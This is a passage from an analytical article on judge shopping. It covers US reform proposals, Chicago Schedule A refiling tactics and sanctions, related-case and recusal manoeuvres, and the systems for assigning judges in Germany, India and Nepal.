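A district-wide draw would still let Texas choose a district where most judges were Republican appointees and California choose one where most were Democratic appointees. Klerman and Klerman therefore recommend assigning litigation of national importance at random across the whole country. With more than 600 active federal trial judges, a plaintiff would have less than a 0.2% chance of getting any particular one, and moving the suit from Amarillo to San Francisco would not change those odds. Congress already uses a similar lottery for appeals courts. As Mead points out, when several parties challenge the same regulation in different circuits, a random draw decides which circuit hears the challenges.

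It would be difficult to decide which suits are important enough. As under the Conference's policy, plaintiffs would have reason to draft a modest complaint and widen it later, and whoever classified the cases could steer them in or out of the lottery. A national draw would also make the governing law depend more on chance, since the judge drawn would normally have to follow the precedents of his own circuit. Above all, a single judge would still decide each case. A judge with very unusual views could draw a case about national policy, and neither side could prevent it.

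Larger panels would reduce that risk. *Restoring Judicial Separation of Powers Act Section-by-Section*, from Representative Casten's office, describes a Democratic bill under which a randomly chosen panel of 13 judges from several circuits would hear cases involving the federal government. Suppose 40% of the country's judges would rule for a certain plaintiff and each judge votes independently. The plaintiff would have a 40% chance of winning before one judge, about 35% before a panel of three and about 23% before a panel of 13. A larger panel is more likely to reach the decision that most judges in the pool would have reached. Each case would also take 13 judges away from other work.

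A 2023 Democratic bill proposed three-judge panels, with direct appeal to the Supreme Court. It would also have capped the chance of any one judge receiving a case, with allowances for districts that had too few judges. Senator Ron Wyden conceded that plaintiffs might still shop among circuits, but thought a panel would be a stronger check on a rogue judge, according to *Democrats unveil another bill taking aim at judge shopping tactics*, from Representative Ross's office.

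### Some choice for both sides

Gugliuzza and Anderson have come to doubt that reforms aimed at particular courts or kinds of case will end judge shopping, because so many litigants have learned what they can gain from it. They suggest in *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* that the only realistic solution may be the "uncomfortable" one of giving both parties some ability to judge shop.

A court could let each side reject one judge before the draw. Suppose a court has five judges, before whom a plaintiff's chances of winning are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A simple draw gives the plaintiff a 50% chance. If the plaintiff rejects the first judge and the defendant rejects the last, the average is still 50%, but the worst either side can draw is a judge who gives it a 30% chance. This would narrow the differences among the judges a party might draw, which random assignment alone does not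 do. In Amarillo it would help only if the court brought in a judge from another division when the defendant rejected Kacsmaryk.

Both sides would need to know the judges well, which would favour parties who can afford experienced local lawyers. The proposal also depends on the parties wanting different judges. In June 2026, neither Texas nor the Justice Department would have rejected O'Connor.

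## Refiling, related-case claims and recusal motions after the draw

Even when a court assigns judges at random, a party can try to get a different one afterward. A plaintiff can drop the suit and file it again, though courts can impose sanctions for refiling to escape a judge. Either side can claim that the case is related to an older one and belongs with that case's judge, or ask the assigned judge to step aside for apparent bias. Some states also have substitution laws that let each party replace one judge without giving a reason.

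### Schedule A suits in Chicago

Chicago's federal court, like Washington's, draws judges from computerised decks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *LR40.1. Assignment of Cases*, the clerks who assign cases have no access to the software that builds the decks, and the court can punish violations of the procedure as contempt. These safeguards protect each draw from tampering but don't limit how many draws a plaintiff gets.

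Some plaintiffs have drawn judges repeatedly in "Schedule A" suits, in which the owner of a trademark, patent or copyright sues many online sellers at once and names them in an attached list. Most are small businesses in China that sell on platforms such as Amazon and eBay. Almost 90% of the country's Schedule A suits are filed in Chicago, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Schedule A*. The plaintiff typically asks for a restraining order that freezes the sellers' assets before the sellers know about the suit. The list often stays under seal, and few sellers appear in court.

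Chicago's judges disagree about when a plaintiff may sue several defendants in one case, a question known as joinder. Eric Goldman, a law professor and persistent critic of these suits, explains in *Greer Burns Law Firm Sanctioned* that some judges accept dozens or hundreds of apparently unrelated sellers in one suit, while others make this practically impossible. Judges also require bonds of different sizes to cover the harm from a wrongful freeze. In August 2025 Judge John Kness concluded that the whole mechanism "should no longer be perpetuated in its present form", according to *Schedule A*, Fackrell's review of the year's developments.

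Sarah Fackrell, a law professor at Chicago-Kent, describes the plaintiffs' main manoeuvre, which she calls "defendant pinching", in *Judge Shopping & Schedule A*. When a plaintiff draws certain judges, it immediately amends its complaint to drop all but one defendant. It then files a new suit against the others, and the court draws a new judge. Some plaintiffs repeat this until they get a judge they want. The name comes from roulette, where a cheat "pinches" a bet by reducing it after seeing where the ball will land.

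A plaintiff that uses pinching leaves few defendants behind. If it sues 100 sellers and draws four judges it doesn't want before getting one it does, it leaves one seller with each of the four and brings the other 96 before the fifth.

The clothing company Blue Sphere was unusually frank about why it refiled. It had sued 218 sellers over alleged counterfeits and drawn Judge Steven Seeger, who required a $10,000 bond for each defendant under a restraining order. The bonds would have totalled $2.18 million, and buying them would have cost 2% of that, or $43,600. Blue Sphere dropped 213 defendants, which cut the cost to $1,000 at the same rate, and sued them again in a case that went to another judge. In January 2023 Seeger ordered the company's lawyers to tell the new judge about this, and the new judge sent him the second suit. Seeger told the lawyers that "Clients have no latitude picking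 a judge", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge warns law firm that 'judge shopping ain't a thing here'*.

The guitar amplifier maker Marshall Amplification sued nine sellers, drew Judge John Blakey and dropped eight of the sellers. According to the law firm Leydig (2026), Marshall had named the same sellers in three earlier suits, and in two of those it dropped all but one after learning who the judge was. In January 2026 Blakey dismissed the suit with prejudice, which bars Marshall from bringing the same claims again. He reasoned that if Marshall believed it could sue the sellers together, it could have argued the point before one of the earlier judges and appealed if it lost.

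Fackrell cites dockets on which plaintiffs drop defendants as soon as certain judges receive the case, rulings by several judges, and admissions such as Blue Sphere's. Together these are strong evidence that pinching happens. They don't show how common it is, because she gives no counts and the sealed lists often hide what became of the dropped defendants.

Some plaintiffs have told judges that they drop defendants to comply with each judge's views on joinder. This is plausible, since a plaintiff can't know before the draw whether its judge will accept 100 defendants, and dropping 99 is one way to comply if the judge won't. But a plaintiff that only wanted to comply could then sue the other 99 separately. Suing them together again puts the same question to another judge in the hope of a different answer. Fackrell argues that whatever the plaintiffs intend, the foreseeable effect is to move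 most of their claims from sceptical judges to more accommodating ones.

A common rule on joinder would remove the excuse and much of the incentive for seeking a new judge, who would apply the same standard. New Jersey's federal court has adopted a district-wide standing order for Schedule A cases. But plaintiffs may respond by filing in other districts. Fackrell reports that Corsearch, a company involved in these suits, has talked of "testing acceptance" outside Chicago.

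By May 2026, some plaintiffs in Chicago had apparently changed their procedure. After drawing certain judges, they still cut the suit to one defendant, but later dropped that one too. Fackrell suspects that they are suing the sellers again somewhere, but the sealed files make this hard to confirm. Closing the first suit may help keep a new one from being reassigned to the same judge, because the most common reason for reassigning a case in Chicago is that it is related to one still pending before another judge.

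Plaintiffs could also sue a few sellers and add many more after drawing a favourable judge. Fackrell reports in *Amending Schedule A* that a defendant accused plaintiffs' lawyers of this in at least one case.

### The arithmetic of repeated draws

Suppose a plaintiff gets *m* independent draws, each with a chance *p* of producing a favourable judge. The chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^*m*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

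If one judge in twelve is favourable, the chance of drawing that judge at least once is about 8% with one draw, 35% with five and 65% with twelve. Twelve draws don't guarantee success because the same judge can come up more than once. Marshall's four suits, for instance, went to only three judges.

The odds improve quickly for a plaintiff who finds several judges acceptable, as the Chicago plaintiffs appear to have done. If four of twelve judges are acceptable, the chance of getting one of them is 33% with one draw, 56% with two and 87% with five.

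A rule that sends every refiled case back to the first judge fixes *m* at 1, so the plaintiff's chance stays at *p* however often it files. But the rule works only if someone recognises the refiled case. Suppose the court catches a share *q* of refilings and returns each one to the first judge, who then keeps it. The plaintiff gets another draw only if the last one failed and the refiling escapes detection, which happens with probability *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Its overall chance of success is *p*(1 − *r*^*m*)/(1 − *r*). The table gives the results when one judge in twelve is favourable.

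| Share of refilings the court catches | One draw | Up to five draws | Up to twelve draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 35% | 65% |
| 10% | 8% | 29% | 43% |
| 50% | 8% | 15% | 15% |
| All | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Even if the court catches only half of the refilings and fines nobody, the plaintiff can't raise its chance of getting a favourable judge much above 15%, because it has to escape detection every time it refiles. Detection matters so much here because a favourable judge is rare. A plaintiff with four acceptable judges in twelve would succeed 33% of the time on its first draw, which the rule doesn't affect.

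### Sending refiled cases back

Many courts send a refiled case back to the judge first drawn. Ohio's *Rule 36.017. Assignment of Refiled Cases* does so unless there is good cause for that judge not to hear the case. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas' *Local Rule 40.1* makes refiled cases easier to detect by requiring the new complaint to identify the old case and its judge. Under the same rule, a lawyer who tries to influence the assignment risks discipline up to disbarment.

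Chicago has a rule for refiled cases too, but its wording leaves room for pinching. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois quoted the rule in *Dvorak v. Granite Creek GP Flexcap I, L.L.C. et al*, where a suit went back under the rule to the judge who had handled an earlier one. The rule covers a refiled case that was "previously dismissed" and involves "the same parties" and the same subject. A plaintiff that keeps one seller in its first suit can argue that it hasn't dismissed that case and that the second suit has different parties. Washington's rule on refiled cases, which appears in an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, has similar wording.

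The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has a rule better suited to pinching. Its *Local Rule 3-3* requires a plaintiff that refiles an action "or claim of a civil action" to ask the court to consider whether the cases are related. That wording fits a plaintiff that drops 99 sellers and refiles against them, because it has given up its claims against those sellers even though the first suit continues.

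Judge John Tharp in Chicago has begun requiring Schedule A plaintiffs to disclose any earlier suits against the same sellers over the same rights, Fackrell reports. This makes refiling detectable even when the defendant lists are sealed, because the plaintiff knows whom it has sued. A rule on refiling doesn't help when a plaintiff sues a few sellers and adds more later, because the plaintiff never files a second suit. The Judicial Conference's guidance on redrawing the judge after an amended complaint is a closer model for that problem.

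### The Alabama dismissals

In April 2022 two teams of lawyers filed suits in the Middle and Northern Districts of Alabama, challenging a state law that made it a felony to provide certain medical treatments to transgender minors. They marked one suit as related to an older case before Judge Myron Thompson, according to the Alabama Political Reporter (2024). The suits instead reached Judge Liles Burke, a Trump appointee whom the lawyers considered a bad draw, and the lawyers were suspicious of how the suits had reached him.

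The lawyers dismissed their suits, and one team filed a new one in the neighbouring district with different plaintiffs. Changing the plaintiffs would have avoided a rule that applies only when the parties are the same. But the new case also went to Burke, who granted emergency relief against the law. He later said the lawyers' "misguided fears of prejudice were for naught", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge sanctions 3 LGBTQ rights lawyers*.

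Burke raised the possibility of judge shopping in an order of April 18, 2022. The order led to an inquiry by a panel of three other judges, who found that 11 lawyers had engaged in judge shopping (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, *Final Report of Inquiry*, 2024). The lawyers denied it, and two of the firms involved publicly defended their conduct. A representative of the Alabama firm Lightfoot, Franklin & White said its lawyers had acted in good faith, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers representing transgender plaintiffs face possible sanctions for alleged 'judge shopping'*.

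In February 2025 Burke sanctioned three of the 11 lawyers. He opens *Boe v. Marshall* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, 2025) by calling judge shopping "a malignant practice" and the refiling "a calculated effort to subvert the rule of law". Bloomberg Law's *Transgender Care Case Lawyers Punished for 'Judge-Shopping'* (2025) reports that he publicly reprimanded Melody Eagan and Jeffrey Doss of Lightfoot and Carl Charles of the civil rights group Lambda Legal, and referred them for further discipline. He also barred Eagan and Doss from the case and fined Charles $5,000, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. *'Judge shopping' lands LGBTQ rights lawyers in hot water with Alabama judge* (So, 2025) adds that he referred Charles for a possible criminal investigation.

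Burke imposed these penalties only partly for dismissing and refiling. He spared the other eight lawyers and singled out these three because they refused to accept responsibility or apologise sincerely. He faulted Charles, who hadn't been on the team that filed the new suit, for making false statements to the panel about a call to Judge Thompson's chambers.

Legal experts told Law360 that the sanctions were unusually harsh and might deter lawyers from bringing similar cases (*Experts Warn Of 'Slippery Slope' In Judge Shopping Sanctions*). The judge whom the lawyers had tried to avoid also decided their punishment, which is uncomfortable, although three other judges had first found judge shopping. By July 2025 the three lawyers had asked the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Alabama, to clear their names (Boysen, 2025, *Attys Blast 'Chilling Message' Of Judge Shopping Sanctions*). The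 appeal was still pending that October, when Burke disputed claims that he had lacked jurisdiction to sanction the lawyers (Boysen, 2025, *Judge Dings Law Profs In Judge-Shopping Sanctions Case*).

### Where lawful dismissal ends

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 41 normally lets a plaintiff drop a suit without the judge's permission until the defendant answers it or asks for summary judgment. The plaintiff might do this to fix a mistake in the complaint or gather more evidence. It can usually sue again, but dropping a second suit over the same claim in the same way counts as a defeat on the merits. This limits the plaintiff to two draws, which would give it a 16% chance of getting the one favourable judge in a pool of twelve. Plaintiffs that drop defendants by amending the complaint may argue that the limit doesn't apply to them.

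Courts treat a lawful dismissal as abusive judge shopping when the plaintiff uses it to move essentially the same claims away from a judge or an unwelcome order. They infer that purpose from the timing, the similarity of the suits and any concealment. *Court “Sanctions” SAD Scheme Judge Shopping* (Goldman, 2025) describes a Schedule A case in southern Florida in which all three were present. On April 8, 2025, Judge Rodolfo Ruiz issued an order setting requirements for Schedule A suits. The plaintiff, Crimpit, dismissed its suit a week later. Three days after that, its lawyer filed an apparently identical complaint against the same 102 defendants in another division, without marking the cases as related. The new judge, William Dimitrouleas, found that the lawyer had abused Rule 41.

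Dimitrouleas fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to notify the defendants, but kept the case. Goldman objects that the lawyer achieved his aim for $1,000 and some damage to his reputation, and he is right that this gives other lawyers an incentive to do the same. The bond cost that Blue Sphere had tried to avoid in Chicago was almost 44 times the fine. Sending the case back to Ruiz would have removed the advantage without anyone having to work out how much it was worth.

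Judge Tharp was stricter with Dongguan Deego, a patent owner that dropped all but one defendant after he asked it to justify suing them together. He had ordered it to tell the court about the earlier case if it sued any of the others again. It sued ten of them in western Pennsylvania without doing so. *SAD Scheme Lawyers Sanctioned for Judge-Shopping* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Deego later admitted choosing that court for its "favorable approach in terms of joinder". Choosing a more favourable district is normally lawful forum shopping, but Deego was evading a direct order. In July 2025 Tharp dismissed its claims against the ten with prejudice and awarded attorneys' fees. He relied on the statute against needlessly multiplying litigation, the rule against unfounded statements to a court, and the court's inherent authority.

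A plaintiff can also try to get a second judge without dismissing the first suit. Randall Ewing and Yasmany Gomez won a $905,000 jury verdict for fraud and breach of contract before Judge Sharon Coleman in Chicago. She had refused to let them add two defendants, so they sued those two separately and drew Judge Kness. In *Ewing v. Carrier*, the appeals judge Frank Easterbrook (2022) called this judge shopping because they wanted two judges to consider their claims so that they could take the better result. He ordered Kness to ask for the second suit to be moved to Coleman. He also wrote that the second judge should act even when neither side objects, because the courts have their own interest in avoiding duplicate litigation.

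A lawyer's motive for dismissing a case is hard to prove, and the lawyer may have a good reason to refile and also want another judge. Courts can more easily check whether the lawyer disclosed the earlier case. A lawyer who discloses it and lets the refiled case return to the first judge gains no extra draw, whatever the motive. If courts always required this, they would seldom need sanctions as severe as Alabama's, and lawyers with ordinary reasons to dismiss a suit would have less to fear.

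### Claiming that a case is related

A related-case rule sends a new case to a judge who already has a similar one. This saves a second judge from having to learn the same facts and reduces the risk of conflicting rulings. But it also lets a party look for a judge it likes and argue that the new case is related to one that judge already has. Suppose one of a court's twelve judges is favourable to a party and has an arguably similar case. If the party has an even chance of persuading the court that the two cases are related, its chance of getting that judge rises from 8% to 54%. Refiling would take about nine independent draws to give it the same chance.

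New York's litigation over stop-and-frisk, the police practice of stopping and searching people on the street, showed the danger of letting the judge with the older case decide whether a new one is related. Judge Shira Scheindlin of the federal court in Manhattan had handled a 1999 suit over street stops. In 2007, as its settlement was about to expire, she told the plaintiffs' lawyers that they could bring a new suit and mark it as related. They did so in 2008, and she accepted the case. In August 2013 she ruled that the city's practices were unconstitutional. That October an appeals panel removed her from the case and ordered a random reassignment, citing her use of the related-case rule and her press interviews. Two weeks later the panel emphasised that it had found an appearance of partiality, but not misconduct or actual bias.

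Her familiarity with the police's conduct was a good reason to keep the new suit with her, but it was a problem that she had suggested both the suit and how to get it assigned to her. When a judge wants a case, as some patent and bankruptcy judges have, someone else should help decide whether she gets it.

The federal court for the Central District of California, which includes Los Angeles, also gives the judge with the older case a large role. Its General Order 26-11 lets that judge consent to take a new one if certain conditions are met, and gives the parties seven days to object. A party must notify the court of a possible connection if any of these applies:

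- The cases arise from the same or a closely related event.
- They raise the same or similar questions of law and fact.
- They would otherwise require different judges to duplicate a substantial amount of work.

In October 2026 the Justice Department and California each used this procedure to propose a different judge. The department had sued on October 15 to stop the state from counting the ballots of suspected noncitizens until officials had verified their citizenship. It claimed the suit was related to a case on voter lists before Judge Mark Scarsi, a Trump appointee. California pointed to a suit over access to its voter rolls, which Judge David Carter, a Clinton appointee, had dismissed in January while harshly criticizing the department. The new suit went to Judge John Holcomb, another Trump appointee, on October 20, but moved to Carter the next day under the general order.

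Under the general order, cases can be related through similar facts or duplicated work even if their legal claims differ. RedState, a conservative site critical of the transfer, argues that the earlier suit concerned access to records under different statutes, while the new one concerned whether federal law prevented the state from counting certain ballots. That difference doesn't settle whether the cases were related. RedState's stronger point is that Carter had decided the earlier suit on the initial filings, before the parties exchanged evidence, so a new judge would have had less work to repeat and the transfer may have saved little time, even if it complied with the order.

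Courts can reduce this risk by giving the decision to someone with less interest in the case, such as the calendar committee that ruled on the *Tripp* suit in Washington. The BOASBERG Act would let the newly drawn judge decide whether to hand over the case. The judge with the earlier case could then not take the new one without the other judge's agreement, but the newly drawn judge may also have an interest, such as keeping a famous case or getting rid of a difficult one.

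### Recusal and substitution

Federal law requires a judge to step aside, or recuse himself, if someone could reasonably question his impartiality. The judge usually decides a recusal motion himself. If he grants it, the court draws again without him, so a party that dislikes its judge has an incentive to allege bias.

In October 2026 Stanley Woodward, the third-ranking official at the Justice Department, asked two federal judges in Minnesota to step aside. Patrick Schiltz was hearing the government's attempt to strip a man of his citizenship, and John Tunheim was hearing a prosecution for illegal voting. Both had criticised the government's handling of immigration cases to The New York Times, and Woodward said their comments created an appearance of bias. Experts on judicial ethics expected the motions to fail, according to CBS News' *Top Justice Department official asks Minnesota judges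 to step aside*. In Washington, Judge Ana Reyes had already rejected a similar motion in a case about a public golf course.

Even if its motion in Minnesota had succeeded, the department would very likely have drawn another judge it had accused, because the previous month it had filed a misconduct complaint against all but one of the state's federal judges. This fits the view of law professors Charles Geyh and Stephen Gillers, who told CBS that the department was trying to discredit the judges. Geyh also thought the wider campaign was meant to quiet them. A recusal motion can put pressure on a judge even if it fails.

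A judge's public criticism of a party can be a legitimate concern, especially if it touches on facts the judge will have to decide. But if general remarks about the rule of law were enough to require recusal, a party could attack a judge, wait for a reply and then demand a new draw. The Judicial Conference advised in February 2026 that judges may publicly defend judicial independence and, in at least some circumstances, defend colleagues against illegitimate attacks.

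Some US states, including Wisconsin, allow a party to replace a judge once without alleging bias. Parties in federal court have no such right. The party must usually ask early in the case, before the judge has made significant rulings, and the court then assigns another judge. This deadline keeps a party from testing a judge's views on the case before deciding whether to ask for a replacement.

A single replacement is much more useful for avoiding an unfavorable judge than for getting a favorable one. Suppose a court has twelve judges and draws the replacement by lot from the other eleven. A party that wants one particular judge raises its chance from about 8% to 17%. A party that fears two of the twelve cuts its chance of ending up with either from 17% to about 1.5%, because it would have to draw one of them and then the other.

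A limit of one change of judge per case restrains a person who goes to court once in a lifetime more than it restrains an insurer with 500 cases a year. The insurer can request a change whenever it draws a particular judge, and so keep that judge out of all its cases.

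## Fixed rules in Germany, the chief justice's choice in India and a lottery in Nepal

German courts generally assign cases by rules that their judges adopt before the year begins, rather than at random. Refiling a suit to get another judge therefore shouldn't work, because the same suit should go to the same judges. In India's Supreme Court, the chief justice decides which judges hear each case. Nepal's Supreme Court worked the same way until its justices revolted against their chief justice in October 2021. That December, they began assigning cases by a lottery held every morning.

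### The lawful judge in Germany

Article 101 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, bans extraordinary courts and the removal of anyone from the jurisdiction of "his lawful judge". The lawful judge is the one who gets the case under general rules in force before it arrived. The Weimar constitution of 1919 had the same guarantee, but the Nazi government still set up special courts.

Under Germany's Courts Constitution Act, each court has a presidium, usually made up of its president and judges elected by their colleagues. Before each year starts, the presidium adopts a plan that assigns judges and cases to chambers. The plan must assign cases by abstract criteria, such as the subject of the dispute, the first letter of a party's name or the order of arrival. The justice ministry has no vote, and anyone may read the plan. Some chambers had more judges than a case needed, and the presiding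 judge chose who would sit. In 1997 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that written rules must settle this in advance too.

Suppose a regional court has four civil chambers. Its plan gives all building disputes to Chamber 1 and divides other suits by the defendant's surname, with A to H going to Chamber 2, I to R to Chamber 3, and S to Z to Chamber 4. A customer who wants to sue a car dealer named Meyer can find out in January that Chamber 3 will hear the suit and who its judges are.

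If Meyer has a partner named Schulz, and the plan assigns cases by the defendant listed first in the complaint, the customer can choose Chamber 3 by listing Meyer first or Chamber 4 by listing Schulz first. The court can prevent this by using the alphabetically first defendant, whatever the order in the complaint. The customer could still leave Meyer out, or add a Mr Adler against whom he has no real claim. But leaving Meyer out means giving up a possible source of payment, and suing Adler would cost money because the loser in a German civil suit normally pays the winner's legal costs.

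If a plan assigns suits by order of arrival, lawyers can try to choose a chamber by timing their filings. When suits go to Chambers 2, 3 and 4 in turn, a lawyer who learns that the last one went to Chamber 2 can file at once to get Chamber 3. The court can make this harder by collecting each day's suits and sorting them by the defendants' names before assigning them. The position of a suit against someone named Meyer then depends on how many people with earlier names are sued that day, which the plaintiff can't know. Sorting helps little when the defendant is named Adler, because that suit will nearly always come first. If a plaintiff withdraws a suit and refiles it, the plan can also return it to the chamber that had it before.

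Prosecutors have more freedom than private parties to choose the court. They may charge a defendant in a regional court instead of a local one if they consider the case especially important. The Constitutional Court accepted this in 1959, on the understanding that judges can review the prosecutor's choice.

Anyone who wants to bribe or threaten a judge can also learn up to a year in advance which judge to approach, whereas a lottery would keep the name hidden until the draw.

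The losing side can check the assignment using only the court's assignment plan and the case file. If the wrong judges heard the case, an appeal court can set the judgment aside without asking whether other judges would have decided differently. The Constitutional Court is more lenient about honest mistakes and generally intervenes only when a court has applied its plan arbitrarily.

### Changing the judge midway

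A presidium may change its plan for assigning cases during the year if a chamber has too much or too little work, or if a judge leaves or is absent for a long time. For example, it could send Chamber 3's next 50 suits to Chamber 4, but it could not move the suit against Meyer to avoid a likely ruling it disliked.

Human rights law sets a looser standard for Europe as a whole. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to an independent and impartial tribunal "established by law". The European Court of Human Rights reads that phrase as covering both the legal basis of the court and the choice of judges for a particular case. States need clear rules and safeguards against arbitrary assignment, but they don't have to use a lottery or a German-style plan.

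In *DMD Group v. Slovakia* (2010), a company was trying to enforce a debt. The president of the district court amended the work schedule so that the case passed to him, and he decided it the same day. The European Court found a violation of Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The president had the power to change the schedule, but he had used it on a single case and ruled so quickly that the company had little chance to object. A German presidium that did the same would have faced this objection under German law. The Convention does not bind India or Nepal.

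### The master of the roster in India

Indian lawyers call the chief justice the "master of the roster" because he alone forms the Supreme Court's benches, the groups of judges who sit together, and decides which cases each bench hears. The constitution does not explicitly mention this role, as the Court acknowledges in the official summary of a 2018 ruling. The power comes from the Court's rules and its earlier decisions.

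The chief justice's power to assign cases came into dispute in November 2017, when a bench led by Justice Jasti Chelameswar ordered that the five most senior judges hear a petition about alleged bribery in a medical college case. Chief Justice Dipak Misra had sat on the college's case, so critics thought he should not choose who heard the petition. The next day he led a larger bench that annulled Chelameswar's order. According to the order of the Supreme Court of India (2017), lawyers had argued that the chief justice of a state's high court already had the power to assign cases and that the institution could not function if the national chief justice lacked it.

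On January 12, 2018, Chelameswar and the three judges next in seniority, Ranjan Gogoi, Madan Lokur and Kurian Joseph, took their complaint to the press. Global Anticorruption Blog's *The "Master of the Roster"* (2018) quotes Chelameswar as saying that chief justices had assigned cases of great national importance "selectively to the benches 'of their preference' without any rational basis". Gogoi confirmed to reporters that one of the cases that prompted the protest was a petition about the death of a trial judge, B. H. Loya.

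The Court upheld the chief justice's power to assign cases twice in 2018. In April, in *Asok Pande v. Supreme Court of India*, three judges dismissed a request for rules on how to form benches. In July, two judges ruled on a petition by Shanti Bhushan, a former law minister. According to the judgment (Supreme Court of India, 2018), Bhushan accepted that the chief justice was master of the roster but wanted the Court to lay down principles for using the power. He also proposed that the collegium, a small group of the most senior judges, assign cases. The News Minute reported that the attorney general, K. K. Venugopal, had warned that this would cause chaos. The judges held that the power belongs to the chief justice "in his individual capacity", according to SCC Online.

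Misra presided over the 2017 bench and the one that decided *Asok Pande*. He did not sit on Bhushan's case, but as chief justice he could choose the judges who would decide whether he should keep that power. This does not make the rulings wrong.

The July judgment defended discretion by saying that a chief justice consults colleagues and considers each judge's interests, abilities, specialisation and capacity for particular kinds of case (reproduced in Tax Management India, 2018). Defenders also argue that a chief justice can avoid giving new cases to a bench in the middle of a long hearing, or find judges overnight for a prisoner facing execution.

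These are good reasons to want the right judges, but most don't require one person to pick the judges for each case. A German plan can give every building dispute to a chamber that knows building law. The federal court in Washington, D.C., randomly assigned a judge to the deportation suit on the Saturday it was filed. Discretion works better than a simple rule when a case is so unusual that nobody planned for it. But such cases are often politically sensitive, and a chief justice's preferences do the most harm in politically sensitive cases.

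India has since made routine assignments more regular. Misra published a list of the subjects each bench would hear, effective February 5, 2018, three weeks after the press conference. Later chief justices expanded the automatic listing of new cases. Since December 2025, the Court's registry has been supposed to list new cases about personal liberty within two working days of checking the papers, so that lawyers need not ask a judge for an early date. Automatic listing limits how much clerks and well-connected lawyers can influence the listing of cases, but the chief justice still decides which judges get which subjects and can form a special bench.

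On October 9, 2026, for example, Justice Sheel Nagu stepped aside from a case about a corruption investigation linked to the office of Punjab's chief minister. Nagu had been chief justice of the high court whose order Punjab was challenging. His colleague Justice Datta said there were 17 other benches and sent the case to Chief Justice Surya Kant to choose one, according to a Punjabi-language report by ETV Bharat (2026). In a draw with equal odds, each of the 17 would have had about a 6% chance of getting the case.

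### The revolt in Nepal

Nepal's chief justice also used to choose the judges for each case. Committees that studied the courts found that some chief justices had formed benches friendly to their own interests and given them the controversial cases, according to Ratopati's *Supreme Court Considers Removing Lottery System for Case Assignment Amidst Judicial Controversy* (automatic translation). In 2021 one of these committees, led by Justice Hari Krishna Karki, recommended automating the case lists and using a lottery until the automated lists were ready.

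Chief Justice Cholendra Shumsher Rana did not act on the report. His colleagues accused him of assigning cases unscrupulously and fuelling corruption, and the press reported that he had sought a share of cabinet posts for his own people, which he denied. *Nepal*, by the International Commission of Jurists, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, reports that on October 25, 2021, 18 of the Court's 19 other justices refused to sit until he resigned. Lawyers joined the boycott six days later. *Supreme Court turns the page with lottery system* (Ghimire, 2021) reported that more than 2,000 hearings did not take place, and for weeks the Court heard only petitions against unlawful detention.

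Rana would not step down, so the justices settled for taking away his power to assign cases. They approved the lottery on November 18 and returned to work on December 1, when the lottery began.

### Drawing the bench each morning

Nepal's lottery assigns justices to benches and then benches to cases. Ghimire describes the steps:

- Officials list the day's cases and sort them into blocks by type and by the size of bench they need.
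- At 10 a.m. the justices gather with the chief registrar, case managers and computer technicians.
- The justices draw lots in order of seniority, starting with any bench of five. Those who draw the numbers one to five form it.
- The rest draw for the smaller benches.
- One justice from each bench draws a block of cases.

The justices now draw coloured balls from a black bag, according to Nepal News' *गोलाप्रथाले जोगाएको न्यायालयको गरिमा* (2026). The senior justices draw first, which gives them no advantage because every justice has the same 1 in 18 chance of getting any particular one of the 18 balls.

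Suppose 18 justices form nine benches of two, and six of them are loyal to the chief justice. If he assigns a case himself, he can always give it to two of the six. Under the lottery, the chance that both judges come from that group is 6/18 × 5/17, or about 10%. A party also learns only that morning who will hear its case, which leaves very little time for bribes or threats.

But a daily draw gives a party another chance at a favourable bench if it can get the hearing postponed after seeing which judges it has drawn. If a postponed case always goes back into the lottery, a 10% chance of a favourable bench becomes about 19% over two draws and 27% over three. Postponement could then be used to evade random assignment in Nepal, as refiling is in Chicago's trademark suits.

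### What the lottery has done

The clearest measured effect of Nepal's lottery was a rise in the share of listed cases that benches could not hear. *Supreme Court lottery system brings semblance of calm after weeks of disruption* (Ghimire, 2022) reports that benches could not hear 471 of the 2,290 cases listed in the first week of January 2022, or about 21%, compared with around 10% before the lottery. The Court's spokesman explained that a chief justice would look into a case's history before assigning it, while the lottery assigned cases without this check.

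Nepal's lottery often assigns cases to justices who can't hear them because of conflict-of-interest rules. Justices can't hear a case they argued as lawyers or decided in a lower court, or one that involves a relative. A justice who issued an interim order can't hold the final hearing either. About half of the 19 justices had been practising lawyers. If each justice were barred from one case in ten, independently of the others, a bench of two would be unable to hear 19% of the cases it drew.

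Prakash Osti, a former justice, called the lottery "myopic". A serving justice told Ghimire that the Court could sort out the blocked cases and give them priority until a bench could hear them. A better remedy might be to check for conflicts before the draw and exclude the justices who have them. This would take staff time and require someone honest to decide who is disqualified, but it would not give the choice of judges back to the chief justice.

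There is much less evidence on whether the lottery has reduced corruption or changed decisions. Nepal News' *Lottery system appropriate to make judiciary transparent, trustworthy* (2024) reports that the then chief justice, Prakash Man Singh Raut, credited it with making the judiciary transparent and credible. But he was not a neutral judge of its success, because he had sat on the Karki committee that recommended it. The lottery's survival is better evidence that other judges and lawyers value it. In May 2026 Ratopati's unnamed sources claimed that the incoming chief justice, Manoj Kumar Sharma, planned to scrap the lottery and use his control of assignments to leave three rivals without cases. The president of the Nepal Bar Association threatened protests, according to Peoples' Review's *Bar chief Mishra warns of protest if SC lottery system is scrapped* (2026). Two days later the Court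 denied having any such plan, the news site Setopati reported.

### The cases outside the lottery

Nepal's lottery does not cover the Constitutional Bench, which interprets the constitution and settles disputes between levels of government. The constitution says that the chief justice sits on this bench and designates the other four members, whom he picks from a list that recently had ten names. A committee of justices concluded in 2021 that a lottery for this bench would therefore be unconstitutional.

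The exception gives the chief justice a great deal of power. He always sits, so he needs only two of the other four judges for a majority. If four of the ten on the list are his allies, he can guarantee a majority by choosing them. A random draw of four names would give him at least two allies about 55% of the time.

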